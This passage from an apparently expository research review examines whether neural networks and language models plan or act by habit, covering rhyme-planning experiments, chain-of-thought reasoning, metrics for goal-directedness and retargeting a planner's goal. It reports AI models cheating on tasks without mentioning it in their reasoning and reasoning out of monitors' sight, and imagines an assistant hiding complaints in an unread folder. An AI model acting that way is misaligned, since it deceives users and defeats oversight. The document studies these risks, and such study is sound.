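These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference from the other models is far too large for the small sample to explain, and steering with many more prompts produced the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

### Why the results differ

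Much of the apparent contradiction among the three conclusions comes from differences in where the researchers intervened and what they required of the words before the rhyme.

| Study | Place of intervention in couplets | Test of the words before the rhyme | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break, whichever worked best | They point to the rhyme more often than chance, without the first line | Planning in all 23 models |
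| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | They make a new rhyme easier to reach, with the first line present | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break separately | None | Causal use at the line break in one of 14 models |

Intervening on the last word of the first line can't distinguish planning from choosing a rhyme at the last moment, because both depend on that word. Suppose an experimenter changes the model's internal representation of "fright" to resemble that of "fear". The model will rhyme with "fear" whether it plans the whole line or retrieves the sound only when it reaches the rhyming word. The line break has no sound of its own, so if an intervention there changes the rhyme, this shows that the model had already moved information about the sound forward before starting the next line.

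The studies largely agree on this point. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line. In four couplets, patching these heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on word choice.

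A model could still plan without using the line break. While writing the second line, it could read the sound directly from the last word of the first line and choose words that lead to a rhyme. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their results don't rule this out for Qwen and Llama. For the same reason, their results show forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but don't establish backward planning.

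The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could look up the new rhyme whatever words it had just written. This could hide a weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes such a tendency easier to detect, but a model passes their test even if its words help produce the rhyme only slightly more than chance. Together, the results suggest that the rhyme somewhat influences the preceding words in most models, but that strong control over a whole line is rare.

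### Planned and improvised code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for planning and found that the same model meets it in some cases but not others. The model must have a feature that promotes a particular future token, and suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text.

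They gave Gemma-2-2B the same line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the standard. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined information about sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Gemma-2-2B improvised this rhyme, as the Anthropic researchers had expected Claude to do, but one couplet is not enough to show that it never plans its rhymes.

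Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. The model already had features promoting "1" before it wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

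The researchers found no clear rule for when the model planned. They excluded cases where suppressing a feature produced nonsense, which reduces the risk of mistaking general damage for the loss of a plan. Some risk remains, since a feature that promotes "1" may have other functions in the program.

They also compared this model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both a correct and a wrong continuation of a formula, and suppressing those for the wrong one led it to the correct formula. Instruction training therefore seems to have made the model better at choosing among plans it could already form. Maar and colleagues also found stronger signs of planning in instruction-trained models.

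### Older and smaller models

All these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from the first half of 2025. The largest open model tested has 70 billion parameters, and Haiku was the small, fast member of its family. Testing newer models this way is difficult, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the activity of closed models and partly because the tools that extract features are expensive to train for large ones.

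Most of the evidence suggests that planning increases with model size, and Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves before backward planning does. Current models probably do more of both, but nobody can calculate how much more from these results, because the changes don't always follow size smoothly. Use of the line break, for example, appeared suddenly between 12 and 27 billion parameters in Gemma 3 but was absent from a Llama model more than twice as large.

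Training methods may matter as much as size. A model trained to predict existing text is given the correct previous words, even when it predicted them wrongly. If it predicted "a" where the text has "an", it still gets "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its failure to plan does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

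## Planning in written reasoning and in language-model agents

Language models now usually write out some reasoning before they answer or act, so the fixed depth of a forward pass need not limit how far ahead they can plan. A model that can't look several moves ahead within one pass may still do so by writing down a move, predicting its result, and using what it has written in later passes. The whole process is then planning, even if each pass produces only a learned response.

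### How writing adds steps

A layer in a transformer can use what earlier tokens produced at the layer below it, but not what they produced higher up. Layer 10 therefore cannot use a result that first appears in layer 50, even at later tokens. If the model writes the result down, the written tokens enter the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use them. A model with *L* layers that answers directly applies at most *L* layers in sequence, while one that first writes *n* tokens can apply up to *L*(*n* + 1). Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so writing 1,000 tokens first raises its limit from 64 to 64,064.

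Researchers call such text a chain of thought. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen traces the idea to the "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues in 2021 and the name to Wei and colleagues in 2022.

Suppose a model has to determine whether the digit 7 occurs an even or an odd number of times in a long list. If it writes "even" or "odd" after each digit, every step depends only on the last word it wrote and whether the next digit is 7. Four stored responses are therefore enough for a list of any length. Habits can carry out a long computation this way without planning, because the model isn't choosing between actions.

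Planning can work the same way. In the small Sokoban level described earlier, a model could write that two pushes to the right leave the box stuck on d3, that two pushes down and two to the right bring it to the target, and that it should therefore push down. Even if each sentence is a stored response to the board and the preceding text, together they amount to planning as long as the predictions determine which move the model makes.

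Text that looks like a plan can come from habit. A model may recite a familiar recipe in the right order without considering any alternative, or choose an action first and then write reasons for it. In planning, the predictions in the text affect the choice of action. An experimenter could test for this by changing one of the predictions and checking whether the action changes.

Training can make a model's written reasoning useful for planning without anyone specifying what it should contain. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results from models that formed their own chains of thought to mid-2023. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning treats the written steps much like internal activations, rewarding them only indirectly, for helping the model reach a good final answer. This favors text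 that helps the model, whether or not it fully shows readers how the model reached its answer.

### How much the model has settled in advance

A model could still plan before it writes, with the text only spelling out the finished plan. To test this, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on the activity at each token of a chain of thought to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task and two main models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

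In the even-or-odd task, with one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51% in both models, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. The whole list was in the prompt, so the models could have combined their running count with the remaining digit, but the probe showed no sign that they had.

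In another task, the models had to decide whether two points in a graph lay on the same loop. The answer again became readable only when the written steps had followed a complete path or loop. Without written reasoning, the models' answers on both tasks were close to random.

A model can plan how to solve a problem without having computed the answer, just as a person can decide to count a pile of coins without knowing the total. Predictions of upcoming tokens and of the reasoning's length are therefore more relevant to planning than predictions of the answer. In the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell with distance. Probes predicted further ahead only on tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting. They predicted the reasoning's length well only when it depended on the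 input's length, which a model can detect without planning.

These results suggest that the models worked out most of their reasoning as they wrote. However, each artificial task had one obvious method, so the models had little to decide in advance about their approach. The models could also have had plans in a form the probes could not read.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. This early answer was less accurate than the one the model gave without a chain of thought, and Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression from pattern matching. When confidence in the early answer was very high, they skipped the written reasoning. This happened for 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the even-or-odd problems. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, so a stored response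 was apparently enough for the questions where they skipped the reasoning.

Most of the text may also be routine. Xu and colleagues measured how well Qwen3-32B's uncertainty about its own tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One standard measure of uncertainty scored 0.72 when averaged over the whole reasoning chain and 0.78 when only the 100 least certain tokens were used. The chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens, so a small part of the text carries much of the information about whether the reasoning will succeed. The model may be choosing between lines of reasoning at those tokens, but uncertainty alone doesn't establish that.

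A model's foresight may also grow as it writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row. The models' activity at one point predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But over the sequence, activity became steadily better at predicting a guess eight tokens ahead, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues argue that a model is less certain how to continue a human's prompt than its own text, so its plans become more stable as it writes.

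Part of this result has a simpler explanation. The models always wrote their most probable next token, which can lead to a repeating pattern in a sequence of numbers. Later guesses would then be easy to predict without any planning, like the even numbers in the earlier counting example.

### Greedy steps and look-ahead

A long chain of thought doesn't guarantee that a model considers where its choices lead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a greedy policy, one that always takes the step with the best immediate score:

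$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \hat u(s,a)$$

Here û(*s*, *a*) scores action *a* in state *s* by how promising it looks now. Suppose one action scores 0.9 and leads to a dead end, while another scores 0.6 and leads to a reward of 100. The greedy policy takes the first action and gets nothing. The loss has no upper limit, because the reward that follows the second action doesn't affect its score. Beam search, which keeps several partial paths at once, fails in the same way if enough dead ends have high scores. Wang and colleagues proved both results. They also proved that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path in some environments where every policy based on local scores gets nothing.

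The paper that introduced the FLARE method used test questions that require following several links through a network of facts. Every question came with a part of the network that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure. The main comparison changed only the rule for choosing the next link. "Look-ahead" tried out short continuations first, while FLARE used Monte Carlo tree search, passed the results back to the first step, and searched again after every move. The experiments also included deliberately built traps, which were links that scored well immediately but led to poor outcomes.

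| Rule for choosing the next link | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, the rules they compared did about equally well, and when they forced a first step that was a trap, all of the rules failed. Early choices therefore caused most of the failures. Search also made up for a weaker model. On one set of difficult questions, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 73.9%, while the much stronger GPT-4o, choosing greedily, scored 68.6%.

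This is good evidence that greedy choice causes these failures, but weaker evidence that written reasoning is greedy. The proofs assume the scores carry no reliable information about later rewards. If û were an accurate estimate of the best return available after each action, the greedy policy would be optimal, and a model can learn such estimates in training. A chain of thought can also contain look-ahead, as in the Sokoban example. In the experiment, a program made the models commit to one link at a time, which is more limiting than letting a model write thousands of tokens before it moves.

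The same study contains evidence that training can close the gap. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that wrote a short thought before each action succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search program. Wang and colleagues describe such training as storing the results of planning in the weights. The training may also have taught the model to compare options in its text, and the success rate is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

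### A language model in a grid world

In the grid-world experiments described earlier, Arghal and colleagues also compared GPT-OSS-20B's activity before and after its written reasoning. A probe identified the contents of 75% of the grid's squares from activity just before the reasoning, but only 60% from activity after it. A decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% before the reasoning to 66.5% after it. Sequences of five or more moves, however, were easier to decode before the reasoning than after.

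The model's internal activity seems to hold a rough map and a vague route before the written reasoning, and mostly the next move after it. This is what one would expect if the model planned in the text and its final activity only carried the decision. But the decoded map may also fade because the model can look up the grid in its prompt whenever it needs to. The decoder's readings are clearly incomplete, since even after the reasoning it got a third of the next moves wrong, although the model was about to write them.

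In grids without inner walls, all of the model's moves were on a shortest route, but in the most maze-like grids only 66.6% were. A stored rule of always moving closer to the goal works perfectly in open grids, so success there is no evidence of planning. The same rule leads into dead ends in mazes, so the drop there could mean that the model relies on it. But a model that plans and makes mistakes on complicated routes could also produce this drop.

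Some errors may come from planning on a faulty map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had looked like the decoded map. However, in open areas two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so many arbitrary moves would fit the map too, which weakens this evidence.

The key mentioned earlier gives a more direct test. The model picked up the key in every run when the key opened a door, but in only 17% of runs when the door was removed. In another grid with no door, two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3% of about 100 runs. An agent unaffected by the key would take that route about half the time, unless it was already biased toward that direction.

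Removing the door resembles devaluing a rat's food, because the key no longer leads to anything the agent needs. A pure habit would have kept the pickup rate near 100%. The fall to 17% shows that the model's behavior depended mostly on whether the key was useful, although the model could have learned to ignore keys when there is no door. The pickups that remained look like habit.

The 67.3% is weaker evidence of habit, despite being the larger number. Taking the key required no extra steps there, so a planner would have a reason to pick it up in case it was useful later. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which could encourage this. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two explanations. If the model wrote that it needed the key for a door, it was planning from a false belief. If it headed for the key without mentioning the key, an attraction learned in training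 would be more likely.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Experiments on text can miss planning that a model does before it writes, and the newest models can do much more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how difficult a math problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe some of the changes they track as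 faster than they had expected.

Forty minutes of a student's work does not correspond to any particular number of steps in a network, because the network may immediately recognize something the student has to work out. Solving a math problem also does not always involve comparing future actions. The result shows that more of the work now happens in the activations, but not how much of that work is planning rather than other calculation or better stored responses.

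In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning if their initial training made them better at predicting text. That improvement could come from richer stored knowledge, longer computations within a single forward pass, or both.

The OpenAI researchers found that some changes to a network's architecture help too, and these are more directly relevant to planning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. If so, it can take more steps before each token than its number of layers suggests, much as the Sokoban network runs through its layers several times before each move. The depth limits researchers measured in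 ordinary transformers may therefore be a poor guide to Astra, and the near-random direct answers of the Qwen models do not show what every current model can do.

The absence of a decision from a model's text is not evidence that the model planned it internally. AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating (completing a task by unintended means) sometimes tried to cheat, and that the models often did not reason about this in their chain of thought. They might have worked out the shortcut in their activations. But a model repeatedly rewarded for shortcuts in training could also take one by habit, without any reasoning to write down.

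### Whether language models can plan

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy, and Pachocki's essay describes models that operate computers and carry out research projects. These abilities make it hard to defend the claim, once made by some critics, that language models cannot plan at all because they only produce a plausible next step.

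The experiments with FLARE also count against the claim, although Wang and colleagues present their results as a failure of reasoning. In FLARE, the language model proposed possible actions and judged which simulated future was best, while a separate program organized the search and the environment supplied the result of each action. The 2024 models could therefore do much of what planning requires but did not reliably combine the steps on their own. A model that has learned to write out alternatives and compare them can do at least some of the program's work.

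Success on a long task still doesn't prove that an agent plans. An agent writing software can make a plausible change, run the program, read the error and try again. It sees the result of each action, so it doesn't have to predict it, and it can undo most mistakes. An agent with good habits could make a lot of progress under these conditions. In Sokoban, by contrast, one bad push can make the level unsolvable, and by the time the agent sees the result it is too late to recover. Tasks where tempting early mistakes can't be undone and feedback comes only at the end would give better evidence of how much current agents plan.

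## How to measure the share of planning

Several of these networks plan at least some of the time. The share of their behavior that comes from planning is harder to measure, because it depends on what one counts.

### Four meanings of "how much"

One could count how many of a network's actions would change without planning, or measure how much worse the network would perform. One could also measure the share of its parameters or computation that does the planning, or how far planning shifts the probabilities of the possible actions. These four measures can give very different figures for the same network.

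Take an imaginary agent that plans with one part of its network and stores habits in the rest. It always takes the action it rates most probable, and its tasks need 20 correct actions in a row. With both parts working, it never fails. Without planning, it would choose wrongly in 6% of decisions, and its chance of completing a task would be

$$0.94^{20}\approx 0.29$$

Planning changes 6% of actions, but without it 71% of successes would be lost. This loss grows with the length of the task, from 6% if one action were enough to 99.8% with 100 actions.

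This calculation assumes that wrong actions occur independently. A task contains 1.2 wrong actions on average. If they always came in groups of six, only a fifth of tasks would contain any, and the agent would lose 20% of its successes instead of 71%. Planning can also change many actions without affecting performance, for example by choosing between two equally good routes.

None of this depends on the size of the planning part. A planning part with 10% of the weights could do much more than 10% of the computation, because a planner can apply a few weights repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does on every square of the board.

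Planning's influence on the output can be measured by how much it raises the probability of the right action. Suppose it raises that probability from 10% to 90% in the 6% of decisions where habit would go wrong, from 70% to 90% in another 50% of decisions, and not at all in the rest. The average rise is 14.8 percentage points, but 10 of those points come from decisions in which the agent would have done the same thing without planning.

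| Measure | Figure for the imaginary agent |
|---|---|
| Actions that planning changes | 6% |
| Successes lost without planning | 71% |
| Weights in the planning part | 10% |
| Average rise in the probability of the right action | 14.8 percentage points |

Real networks show similar gaps. In many of Leela's forgotten puzzles, look-ahead made the right move more probable without changing the move played. The planning features that helped Qwen-3 models choose "an" over "a" accounted for only a small part of the influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the remaining influence comes from features that promote both articles.

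The right measure depends on the purpose. Predicting an agent's next action requires knowing the share of actions that planning changes, while judging whether the agent would still be capable without planning requires knowing how much performance drops when planning is removed.

### Contributions that do not add up

Even when performance is the agreed measure, planning and habit may not have separate shares that sum to the whole. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time with both parts, 60% with planning only, 50% with habit only and 0% with neither. Removing planning from the complete agent lowers its success rate by 40 percentage points, but adding planning to an agent with neither part raises it by 60. For habit, the corresponding figures are 30 and 50.

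One solution is to average over both orders:

$$\text{planning}=\tfrac{1}{2}(60+40)=50,\qquad \text{habit}=\tfrac{1}{2}(50+30)=40$$

These figures do add up to 90. They are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies the method to the units of neural networks. With more than two parts, one averages over every order in which the parts could be added, so an exact calculation for ten parts requires measuring the network's performance with each of the 1,024 combinations of parts.

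But the average doesn't show how the parts work together. A second agent might also succeed 90% of the time with both parts, but only 20% with planning alone and 10% with habit alone. Its Shapley values would again be 50 for planning and 40 for habit. Yet removing planning would lower its success rate by 80 percentage points, twice as much as for the first agent.

The difference between the effect of removing a part and the effect of adding it is an interaction effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that a standard form of activation patching includes this effect in its estimate of a component's importance. In the first agent, the interaction is 90 − 60 − 50 + 0 = −20 points, because the parts can partly substitute for each other. In the second, it is +60 points, because each part depends on the other.

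Planners often need habits. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it by tree search. When they replaced its usual search with one that tried every action without using the learned policy as a guide, performance fell sharply. In Sokoban, the agent did substantially worse than the learned policy did with no search.

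Interactions can be large in language models too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium by the effect of disrupting each one, then by the effect of restoring it, on a task where the model must work out which of two names comes next. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. In GPT-2 small, disrupting the 26 heads of a known mechanism did more damage than disrupting all 144 heads.

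Testing components one at a time can make a mechanism look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same problem on a larger scale in image-recognition networks. Removing all the blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as the losses from removing each block separately would suggest.

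### Why the figures can mislead

Researchers usually look for planning where they expect to find it, as with the filtered chess puzzles. Suppose hard cases like these make up 2% of an agent's decisions, and planning changes 40% of actions in them but only 1% elsewhere. A study of only the hard cases would report 40%. Across all decisions, planning changes about 1.8% of actions, and more than half of those changes occur outside the hard cases, so an accurate estimate needs a large random sample of ordinary decisions.

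The measured share of planning also depends on which agent's decisions go into the sample. An agent without planning soon makes a different move and gets into positions the complete agent would never have reached. Comparing the two agents' choices in positions from the complete agent's game therefore gives a different result from letting each agent play its own game.

Ablation can do more damage than the loss of planning alone would. If a network's normal activity fills a circle of radius *r*, combining the horizontal coordinate of a point on the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point about 1.41*r* from the center, well outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to show how patching can create activity that the network never produces. They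 also found such activity with three common methods. Later layers may respond to it through pathways that are normally inactive, so even an expected result can come from the wrong mechanism.

Kousar and Zia tested how much of the damage from ablating a block came from losing what the block had computed. They replaced each block's output with its average, then made a control change of the same size by shuffling the change's values among the channels. In the smallest network, a single ablation reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change reduced it by almost exactly as much. In an older network, DeiT-Small, some ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the method can detect a difference.

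Another option is to choose the replacement more carefully. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that lets the rest of the network perform as well as possible. This reduces the damage from an unsuitable replacement, though even the best constant can be unnatural for some inputs.

Habits that copy a planner's past output can make planning look more common than it is. Hamrick and colleagues measured this in MuZero, a program whose search they could switch off. They scored performance on eight tasks, with 0% for an untrained network and 100% for the full program. A version that used search throughout training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3%, compared with 46.7% for a version that had looked only one step ahead in training.

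Most of the benefit of planning was already in the learned policy by the time the agent acted. Search at that point added little in most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in one of the control tasks. How often an agent's actions match a planner's is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent plans when it acts.

### Scores from behavior alone

Two proposed scores avoid the difficulties of looking inside a network by measuring goal-directedness from behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. Their score for a policy π and a goal *U* is

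$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{K}\right)\right]$$

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the best comparison policy π̂ predicts the agent's behavior than random guessing among the *K* available actions does. The comparison policies pursue *U* with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible.

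In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing, which gives each side a probability of 0.5, averages −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and so would one that always avoided it, because its behavior is equally predictable from the goal.

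The score behaved sensibly in simple tests in a small grid world. It fell as the researchers made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

However, the formula does not depend on how the mouse chooses. One mouse might simulate both routes and compare the outcomes, while another has learned to turn toward the smell of cheese. If both turn toward the cheese equally often, they get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining mechanisms could have advantages, and suggest applying their score to a network's internal states in future work.

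Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead whether a model makes full use of the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the model's result on a task, and "best" is the best result possible with the model's own abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings vary slightly each time. The researchers first test how accurately the model can estimate a single block's height, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual ones 16 cm, the score is 0.5.

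Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

This score separates effort from ability, but it doesn't separate planning from habit. A model that measures every block ten times out of habit could score 1, whereas a model that weighed the benefit of another measurement and decided it wasn't worth the effort would score lower, even though it had considered the consequences. Everitt and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in one of their additional tests, which counts how many measurements a model takes. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, so a high count can reflect repetition instead of persistence.

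Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. For example, a mouse's goal could be described as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description can give a different score. They conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits the system. A measure of planning depends less on naming the goal exactly, but researchers still have to choose where planning ends and habit begins. The result need not be arbitrary if they state their choice and show how the figure changes with other choices.

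### An experiment on the Sokoban network

The Sokoban network offers the best chance of getting a usable figure, because researchers know roughly where it stores its plans and which weights extend them. Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment of clearing the path channels is a starting point, but it also removes the contributions of habits.

A more selective experiment would keep those channels and interfere only with the weights that pass arrows and wall signals from square to square. At each square, the experimenters would replace what these weights contribute with values recorded on other boards that look the same within two squares of it. The network could then still respond to familiar surroundings, but a push could no longer depend on where the route leads further on.

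Researchers would have to check that the alteration switches planning off. One way is to build pairs of levels that differ only in a distant wall that changes which first push is correct. The normal network should change its first push between the two levels, and the altered one should not. If the altered network also changes its push, either some planning remains or it has stored a response to distant walls.

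The main test would use 2,000 ordinary levels drawn at random. The normal network would play each level while an altered copy received the same boards. The copy would be altered from the first move, because one altered halfway through could follow a plan it already had. At every step, the experimenters would record whether the copy gave a different move the highest probability and how much its probabilities differed from the normal network's. A conventional search program could then determine which of the copy's different moves would make the level unsolvable.

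Next, the altered network would play the same levels by itself to measure how much its performance drops. With 2,000 levels, a solve rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. As a control, the experimenters would also make shuffled changes of the same size. If the normal network solved 95% of levels, the altered one 40% and the shuffled controls 88%, general disturbance could explain 7 of the 55 lost points. The other 48 points would be a reasonable estimate of what planning adds to a network that keeps its habits.

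To measure the interaction, the experimenters would also need a version of the network with planning but without habits. This version is harder to make because learned preferences affect which routes the network starts to build. They could give all the initial arrows equal strength and remove the preference for straight lines over turns. Testing this version, and another that also had planning removed, would complete the four success rates needed to calculate Shapley values. Those values would be less reliable than the 48-point estimate because nobody has identified all of the network's habits.

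Repeating the test on unfamiliar layouts would show whether the network now does by habit what it once had to plan. If so, switching planning off should hurt performance less on familiar levels than on new ones of similar difficulty. The experimenters should also vary the two-square limit that separates habit from planning, and report the whole range of results if the figure changes a lot between one square and three.

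The result could be, for example, that on ordinary levels, planning more than two squares ahead changes 9% of moves and adds 48 percentage points to the solve rate. This would apply only to one small network and one game. The same experiment on Leela would probably underestimate planning, because researchers have identified only some of the routes that carry information about future moves. The experiment is even less feasible for language models, because the mechanisms found so far differ from task to task and researchers don't know of a set of components to switch off.

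## The case for aligning the part that plans

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. If both planning and habit shape a network's behavior, researchers have to decide how to divide their effort between the two. One position is that they should concentrate on planning, even if it produces few of the network's actions, because those few may carry most of the risk.

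### How a small share can carry most of the risk

Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, 1% by planning and the rest by habit, and one in a thousand of each kind does harm. Habit then causes 990 harmful actions and planning causes 10. If a harmful action from habit does 1 unit of harm on average and one from planning does 1,000, planning accounts for 10,000 of the 10,990 units, or 91%. If both do the same amount of harm, planning accounts for only 1%. In this example, planning causes most of the harm only if a harmful action from planning does more than 99 times as much harm as one from habit, so the argument works only if there is a reason to expect such a large difference.

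Langosco and colleagues provide part of the case for aligning the planner. They argue that an agent that lacks skill in a new setting causes accidents, while an agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their own agents may have pursued wrong goals by reflex, but a planner can also find means that never came up in training.

An office assistant that has learned to keep the number of customer complaints low could do so by habit or by planning. If it works by habit, it apologizes and offers refunds because those responses earned reward. A planner might predict that removing the complaint form would work better. Developers can train it not to remove the form, but with the same goal it can look for another way, such as sending complaints to a folder nobody reads. Correcting the goal would address all of these workarounds at once.

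*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes the policy favors. The paper also cites evidence that learned planning can carry over to problems harder than those in training. Training gives the least guidance in unfamiliar situations, so a capable planner with a wrong goal could do the most damage there.

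However, planning may not decide what a network does in unfamiliar situations. In many of Leela's forgotten puzzles, a learned preference for caution helped override look-ahead. The argument therefore applies best to agents in which planning usually overrides learned habits when the two conflict.

### Retargeting the search

The most direct proposal for aligning a planner is to leave its planning ability alone and replace its goal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, called this "Just Retarget the Search." Interpretability is the study of what happens inside networks, and Wentworth argued that if its tools became good enough, developers could use them to align a system directly. In symbols, the change is

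$$\text{plan}=\operatorname{search}(s,\,G_{\text{learned}})\quad\longrightarrow\quad\text{plan}=\operatorname{search}(s,\,G_{\text{intended}})$$

where *s* is the situation and *G* is the goal. The search procedure and the network's knowledge of the world stay the same.

The proposal assumes that the network has a concept of something developers would want it to aim for, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people). This assumption rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to form similar concepts because the structure of the world makes some ways of dividing it up more natural than others. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that the closer a network's concepts are to human ones, the less work it takes to specify a target. Wentworth guessed that "user intention"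 would be easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values," and that developers would probably have to build the target from several concepts.

Wentworth also assumes that training produces a general search process that takes its goal as an input. This assumption goes further than the mesa-optimization argument, because a network could search effectively for one fixed goal and have no place to insert another.

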